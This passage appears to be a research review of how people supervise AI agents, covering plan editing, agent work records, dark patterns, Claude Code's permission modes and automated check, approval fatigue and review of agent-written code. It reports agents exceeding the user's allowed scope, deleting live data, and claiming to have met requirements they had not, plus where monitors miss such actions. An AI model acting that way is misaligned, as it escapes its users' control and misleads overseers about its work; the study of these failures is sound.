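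The agent's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair each had a fault. Its plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. Pilot participants had also rated the first three tasks as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a faulty plan.

### A flight booking in the four groups

In the flight task, the user wanted to fly from London to Amsterdam the next morning and return that night. The agent's plan had four main steps: find an outbound flight, book it, find a return flight and book that.

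When people took part in neither stage, the agent followed its original plan, and one of 63 bookings went wrong. People who took part only in the execution saw, for example, a flight search with the cities, date and time of day filled in, and could click "Proceed" or change it. Six of their 64 bookings went wrong. People who could only edit the plan lowered its average quality from 5 to 4.6 on a five-point scale, and five of their 61 bookings failed. When people took part in both stages, six of 60 failed. The differences in failed bookings were not statistically significant. The original plan already had the top score, so users had nothing to fix in it, and some of them made it worse.

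The table gives the results for all six tasks. The percentages for each task are the share of correct results.

| Outcome | Neither | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card payment (faulty plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair (faulty plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
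| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

The last row leaves out cases where a user's edits had made the plan worse.

### Repairing faults and adding new ones

The clearest benefit came from checking the execution of the Japan trip. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

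In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the agent put both into one step of the plan. Because each step produced only one action, the agent made the first transaction and skipped the second. The fix was to split the step in two, as a tutorial had explained, but only about 12% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

Editing the plan did the most harm in the alarm task, where the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 on weekday mornings, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. Although the original plan was correct, the option to edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who did not check the execution.

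Across all six tasks, involvement had no significant effect on the share of correct results. On average, eight people involved in both stages together completed about one more task correctly than eight people involved in neither. They also took longer, and the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

Editing a faulty plan seemed to help only when people also checked the actions. Across the three tasks with faulty plans, people who did both got 47% right, against 38% for those who checked the actions but couldn't edit the plan. When nobody checked the actions, people got 37% right with plan editing and 41% without it. The researchers did not test this pattern, so it could be chance. It may also arise because people who damage a plan while editing it can still repair some of the harm during execution.

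Even with a plan of the highest quality, the agent failed in 235 of 717 attempts, mostly on the Japan trip. In nearly all of these failures, it entered a wrong detail, such as a parameter that didn't match the request, or could not produce a valid action.

A newer experiment found more benefit from planning. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. A plan may therefore help mainly by preventing problematic actions. He and colleagues measured whether the whole task succeeded, which also depends on whether users spoil plans that were fine.

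### What involvement does to trust

In the experiment by He and colleagues, taking part made no significant difference to stated trust in the agent, which averaged about 3.5 out of 5. But it made people less confident in the stage they took part in, whether that was the plan or its execution. People who took part in neither were the most confident.

Involvement also increased people's mental load, most of all for those involved in both planning and execution. Planning affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while execution affected effort and how well people thought they had done.

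Looking for mistakes did not make people better at telling good plans and results from bad ones, although the researchers had expected it to do so by making them more critical. To measure calibrated trust in the plan, they asked participants whether carrying it out would produce a correct outcome. A "yes" counted as calibrated if the plan had the top quality rating, and a "no" if it had any lower rating.

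One weakness of this measure is that a plan's rating did not always predict the outcome. In the group with no involvement, 79% trusted the faulty plan for the card payment and so counted as badly calibrated, yet the payment task succeeded 78% of the time. For the Japan trip, 81% trusted the plan and counted as well calibrated, although 94% of the trips came out wrong. The measure of trust in the result is sounder because it compares people's beliefs with what happened, but it did not differ between the groups either.

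Some of the trust was misplaced by any measure. In each group, between 73% and 89% of participants trusted the currency plan, which succeeded at most 13% of the time. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for, which is probably why people found them convincing. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

A lack of feedback may also explain why involvement did not help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who learned the right answer after each conversation with an assistant adjusted how much they relied on it. Another 128 students did the same tasks without feedback, and their reliance did not change, however often the assistant had misled them. He and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether each task had succeeded, so their participants may have had little to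 learn from.

More control can raise trust even when the agent performs no better. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people supervised an agent through both a chat and a control console. The study replayed the same agent actions in both conditions, but average trust was 4.36 with the chat and 5.54 with the console. Participants also felt more able to recover from mistakes with the console. Their median time to intervene was 20 seconds longer with the console, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If trust scores rise after an employer adds controls, that doesn't show that people have become better at judging the agent.

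Trust also depends on the task. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) rated their trust in one general-purpose agent on five tasks. Email was the only task for which their wish to approve the agent's actions exceeded their trust in it, a difference that a single trust score for the agent would have hidden. A sent email can't be undone, whereas the students could ignore a bad suggestion.

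### Reading the record of an agent's work

Someone who doesn't want to watch every step an agent takes can read a record of the steps afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a form of record that helps people find mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

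In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and saw its usual record, which contains the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

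The second study tried three shorter versions of the record:

| Version | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | The requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

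Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, which varied between versions. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which doesn't rule out an error such as a wrong price. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four finished answers with this version and four with the usual record. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

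| Measure | Usual record | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the reported percentages and averages. By these counts, people caught no more errors with the new version than with the usual record. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new version because people using the usual record rejected two correct answers. People found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new version, but with so few participants the true saving could be zero.

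The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer are unlikely to check it again. The green ticks may have contributed to this rise, because the researchers wrote the specification by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A refund clerk would have the same problem if a screen showed "delivery date checked" whenever the assistant claimed to have checked it.

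Detection could be worse in everyday use. Participants had about five minutes per answer and full use of a browser, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary life. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people most readily described checking less when programming with AI, where missed defects can remain in the finished code.

An agent's record may also leave out an important choice, such as the choice not to visit a particular website. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets a test for monitors that look for such omissions, in which they must identify consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention and point to evidence that the user can check.

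### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Agents also encounter dark patterns, which are website designs that mislead visitors, such as boxes ticked in advance and false claims that an offer is about to end. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised eight done by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They supervised Operator by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing.

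The researchers report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of 16 tasks, but four of those were ties. When supervising, people did better on ten designs and worse on two.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because it is between people without an agent and people with one. In an earlier phase, Operator worked without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table divides the tasks by that result, and its averages weight each design equally.

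| Designs | People alone avoided the manipulation | People supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| Five where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

For the first 11 designs, the agent was probably the main reason supervisors avoided the manipulation. For the other five, the outcome depended on the person, and supervisors failed to stop the manipulation nearly half the time. One site misled visitors into thinking they needed an account. Only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. With about 11 people per task in each condition, this difference amounts to one or two people, but it shows that a person can make a bad decision even when the agent asks for permission.

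People often avoided manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This cautious strategy worked even when they had not recognised the manipulation. But a shopper who ended the task did not get the item, so the avoidance rate does not measure how much work was completed.

Supervision narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was looking at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants were happy to let it fill in forms but wanted to choose products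 and spend money themselves.

### How often should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that stops for review after every action wastes time, but one that stops only at the end may have built an hour of work on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a problem of minimising time. In its model, a person who finds an error goes back to the last checked step, checks the later steps in order and corrects the first mistake. The agent then redoes everything from that point.

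Suppose the person has checked step i and the next check is at step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + B(m − 1)]

Here C is the time for the check, D the time to find the mistake, F the time to explain the correction and R the time the agent needs to redo the work. B is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step, and the sum covers every step m between the two checks. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to stop.

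Whether a check partway through a task saves time depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, with a check after the fifth. If there is an error in the first five steps, the check saves the agent from repeating the last five, which would take 100 seconds. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of such an error, so the check saves about 41 seconds on average. For an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, it saves about five seconds. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile only for the less reliable agent.

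Zhou and colleagues tested the calculated schedule on 48 people in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did all three tasks both with checks at the calculated points and with a single check at the end, in varying order. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

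The agent's own execution took up 78% of that time, so most of it was not work for the user. With extra checks, people spent more time confirming steps but less time looking for mistakes, and the agent had less to redo. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs would save less time than the headline figure suggests and would be interrupted more often.

The model also assumes that a person who checks a step always knows whether it is right. In the researchers' own preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs, and the people reading Magentic-UI's record missed nearly half of the wrong answers. If people miss errors that often, extra checks will save less time than the model predicts. The researchers also put an error into six of every seven runs in the experiment, so the 13.5% saving applies to an agent that nearly always makes a mistake.

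### Older experiments and newer agents

The agents in these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo was poor at turning a plan into actions, and Zhou and colleagues based their simulation on agents that completed only about a third of such tasks without error. By August 2026, *CURA* (2026), a paper on automatic alarms for agents that operate computers, cited systems reported to outperform humans.

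The benefits of involvement are therefore the finding least likely to hold for current agents. These agents should rarely combine two currency transactions into one step, so users have less to fix. The harm from editing a correct plan matters more when most plans are correct. If people behaved as they did in the experiment by He and colleagues, and nine plans in ten were good, involving them in both planning and execution would slightly lower the share of correct results.

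The difficulty of spotting plausible mistakes is more likely to persist. Participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers from an agent running on GPT-5, a far stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers selected the agent's answers so that half would be wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often the agent errs. But a better agent's remaining mistakes may well be harder to see.

People also give better agents longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, roughly the same as an agent that gets 90% right over ten steps, but its supervisor has ten times as many steps to check for errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of agents that failed them, warns that serious failures may go unnoticed in longer work. It recommends that people put less effort into approving individual actions and more into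 setting and revising the terms on which the agent works. With the refund assistant, a clerk would decide which refunds it may pay and change those limits during the day, instead of reading every email.

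## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

A coding agent writes and changes software by running commands on its user's computer. A command can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the usual safeguard is to ask the user first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that this requires users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic, which makes the widely used coding agent Claude Code, has published the largest experiment on how well people make these decisions.

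### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code lets users choose how closely to supervise it. The first two columns of the table follow Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Level of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project | The user approves each edit, command or connection |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the project | The user reviews edits afterwards and approves most other actions |
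| Plan | Explore the project, but not change it | The user approves the plan |
| Don't ask | Read files and take actions the user has allowed in advance | Standing permissions; Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Auto | Whatever an automated check lets through | The check decides, and the user steps in after repeated blocks |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody checks |

Users can also give standing permissions in other modes, for example by always allowing the command that runs their tests.

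The newest option is auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced in March 2026 as a middle path between approving every command and letting them all run without approval. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, then allows most actions that only read files or edit the project. A second AI model checks nearly everything else. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

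When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped the agent from assigning a role with full administrative control. Claude Code resumes asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so people see few of the doubtful cases. By contrast, selective automation in the fact-checking experiment sent all the uncertain statements to people.

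Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, and later on all of them.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To support that decision, Anthropic compared the check with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

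The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
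| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised the total to 943, increasing the detection rate by about half a percentage point, but testers would have had to answer every prompt. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

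Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The decline fits the complacency found in the 1993 flight-simulator experiments. But Anthropic does not say how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If it appeared after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been those who answered fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

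Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

A command that would wipe a company's database would alarm someone who works there, but not testers with little to lose in a disposable test environment. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, or may have reassured them that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its account of the study doesn't list the dangerous commands.

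Two smaller experiments suggest that people can catch more than 13.6%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoices. A conventional prompt showed an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so nothing looked wrong. Other versions of the prompt also showed the user's instruction and the file's history.

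In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table's figure for this experiment is calculated from the reported counts and differences.

| Experiment and type of approval | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests that people refused |
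|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usual prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 | about 60% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern is plausible. People who see an unsafe request every minute or two learn to expect them, and they have little time to tire over a dozen decisions. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in that respect. The other two experiments show that people can recognise many unsafe actions when they are looking for them and the prompt contains the relevant facts.

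The median decision took 33 seconds with the most informative prompt, compared with 16 with the conventional one, which would add almost half an hour to a day with 100 prompts. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%). Most of the safety gain came from giving people more information. Turning that information into a single statement of the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference.

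Yan also tested standing permissions. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than approving each action did. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

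A third group in that experiment had an automated reviewer, which blocked about 54%, slightly less than people blocked when they approved each action. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its check did far better than people.

### What the check cannot know

A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the rate of false blocks, since blocking every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's experiment compared people and the check only on dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which interfered more with legitimate work.

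Anthropic had measured false blocks separately in March, when an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

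Even a false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistaken. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the check catches nine. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so more than four-fifths of its blocks would be wrong. These mistakes do limited harm, because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false block. But Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, claims that blocks in about 10% of sessions show the check is doing useful work. Since most of those blocks could be mistaken, someone would have to examine them to know whether the claim is right.

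An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents maintenance tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 that were within it (37%), a difference that could easily be chance. The checks in the other two products missed even more of the forbidden actions.

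The main reason was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files must stay. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and repeated the decisions, the miss rate of Claude Code's check on its own agent's actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action.

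Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False blocks in a second set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Anthropic's commands were "clearly dangerous", while those in the test by Yang and colleagues were often harmful only because of whose files they affected. People working on their own projects often know whose files are whose without having said so. Anthropic's testers didn't have this knowledge, so the gain from 937 to 943 may understate what a user could add. Users can also give the check this knowledge by stating the limit at the start, which takes much less effort than reading every command.

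### What the usage records show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless and useful. Measuring how many dangerous commands get through requires planting errors or reviewing the approved commands later.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone who wants a different design or another step selects "No, keep planning" for reasons unrelated to safety. Users may also choose plan mode because they intend to discuss the plan.

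People's settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may overstate their care in a survey, and someone who reads a command carefully may still not recognise the danger.

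Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Even a reviewer who reads every line of the finished code may not learn that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve.

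Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions is harder to interpret. Its safety system flagged sessions for review in May and June 2026, and a model then graded how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

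These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, the reported rates would mean 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions overall, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

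Users also chose their own mode, and some return to closer supervision for risky work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each command on live infrastructure by hand. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode.

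The productivity figure has a similar weakness. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review), but enthusiastic or prolific developers may have been the first to switch. The count also leaves out the time people spent reviewing and repairing those changes, so it doesn't measure throughput. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, which shows that the mode removes prompts but not how much more work people complete. Anthropic's comparisons don't measure users' trust in the agent.

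### The argument from approval fatigue

Anthropic cites fatigue as a reason to replace most human approvals. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also start from the problem of fatigue, but they want developers to design agents around the needs of the people who supervise them.

According to the paper, the user is trying to get something done and must also judge whether each step is safe. To judge one request properly, the user needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, but the agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer": after many routine approvals, people stop paying close attention, and over a longer period their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned.

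Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could make agents worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI models. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful supervision even harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not test this possibility.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline in attention within a session but provides no evidence about lost skill, for which the colonoscopy studies gave mixed results. The experiment also suggests a limit to some of the paper's remedies, such as enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. If a break only restored Anthropic's testers to their early performance, they would still approve about five in six of the dangerous commands.

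Other remedies in the paper change the decision itself. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the related actions together or, when the stakes are high, ask what assumption an approval rests on. Employers could plant known errors and give people who miss them a break or more training. They could also make sure that whoever approves an action does not benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of supervising well.

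The paper considers the objection that better tools will solve the problem. It replies that explanations still depend on attention, which fatigue reduces, and that no interface can make up for sessions that are too long. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since better prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but 12 decisions are too few to show whether the benefit would last through a working day. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act.

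Asking reviewers to approve more actions can make a system less safe, because they tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to judge all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a filter sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. But Turan assumed the rate of decline instead of measuring it in people. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so they would still miss most of them with fewer routine prompts, unless the remaining prompts also became easier to judge.

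### Limiting what the agent can reach

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he is concerned that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent proposed ten such commands and the check's mistakes were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got through. Outside testers hired by Anthropic found auto mode highly resistant to deliberate attacks, but Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result.

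Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious damage. When auto mode first appeared, Willison (2026) wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts access to files and network connections in fixed ways. Those limits apply even if nobody notices a dangerous command. Anthropic's engineers say sandboxes take work to maintain because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need outside access break the isolation.

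Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment gives little reason to expect that review to work well if those changes are scattered among hundreds of routine prompts. Users can instead keep auto mode on and require a prompt only for chosen commands, such as those that publish code. According to Vorwerck, a manager at the health company Garner Health did this for messages to other people. People may read three prompts a day more carefully than 300, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

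## Reviewing code an agent has finished

Many developers let a coding agent work without interruption and review the code afterwards. This spares them permission prompts, but they must then judge code that they did not write and that usually looks complete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said that reviewing an agent's code was generally not a challenge.

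The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* had similar results. People described checking a few visible functions and moving on without reading the code. The researchers then ran an experiment to measure how often programmers catch a mistake when nothing draws their attention to it.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, a short piece of a program that does a single job, such as building a waiting list. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run automated tests on the function and could submit it only once it passed. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

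The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In two more, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. In the other two, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants reviewed each kind of code once in each round of three tasks. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

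In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should have a total of zero, but this code would give $50. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find it, participants had to test a refund or read the relevant lines.

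Nine of the 12 people who got this version of the billing task fixed it, the best result for any silent defect. The worst result was one person in 12, for a defect in a function that merged overlapping class times for each room. The agent had used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function also merged back-to-back classes.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. The table shows how far they got in each round.

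| What the participant did | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed without going through all the earlier steps.

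Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising and fixing defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks. The smaller improvements in the second and third rows could be due to chance.

Participants may have done better in the second round because of practice or because they had become suspicious. One who had failed a task in the first round thought there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. The lower rate is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary work, where nobody tells reviewers after three changes which ones were wrong.

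People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the other defects. Tasks that took longer also did not always have more fixes. People fixed the defect once in the class-times task, which took an average of 8.7 minutes, and nine times in the billing task, which took 6.1 minutes.

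Skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Employers should therefore choose reviewers for how well they know the programming language rather than how much they use agents.

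### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

The researchers separated three things that the word "oversight" can mean:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence in the final code and the thoroughness of their checking, each from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running it on new examples or going back to the requirements.
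- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

Good scores on the first two did not guarantee the third. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% (34 of 43) of the tasks where they left a silent defect in the code. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a manager will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure the code is right. Confidence also hardly fell after the first round, although participants had by then seen their results.

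Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. A second look may be worthwhile when a reviewer reports being less thorough than usual, but ranking reviewers by their own ratings would be a mistake.

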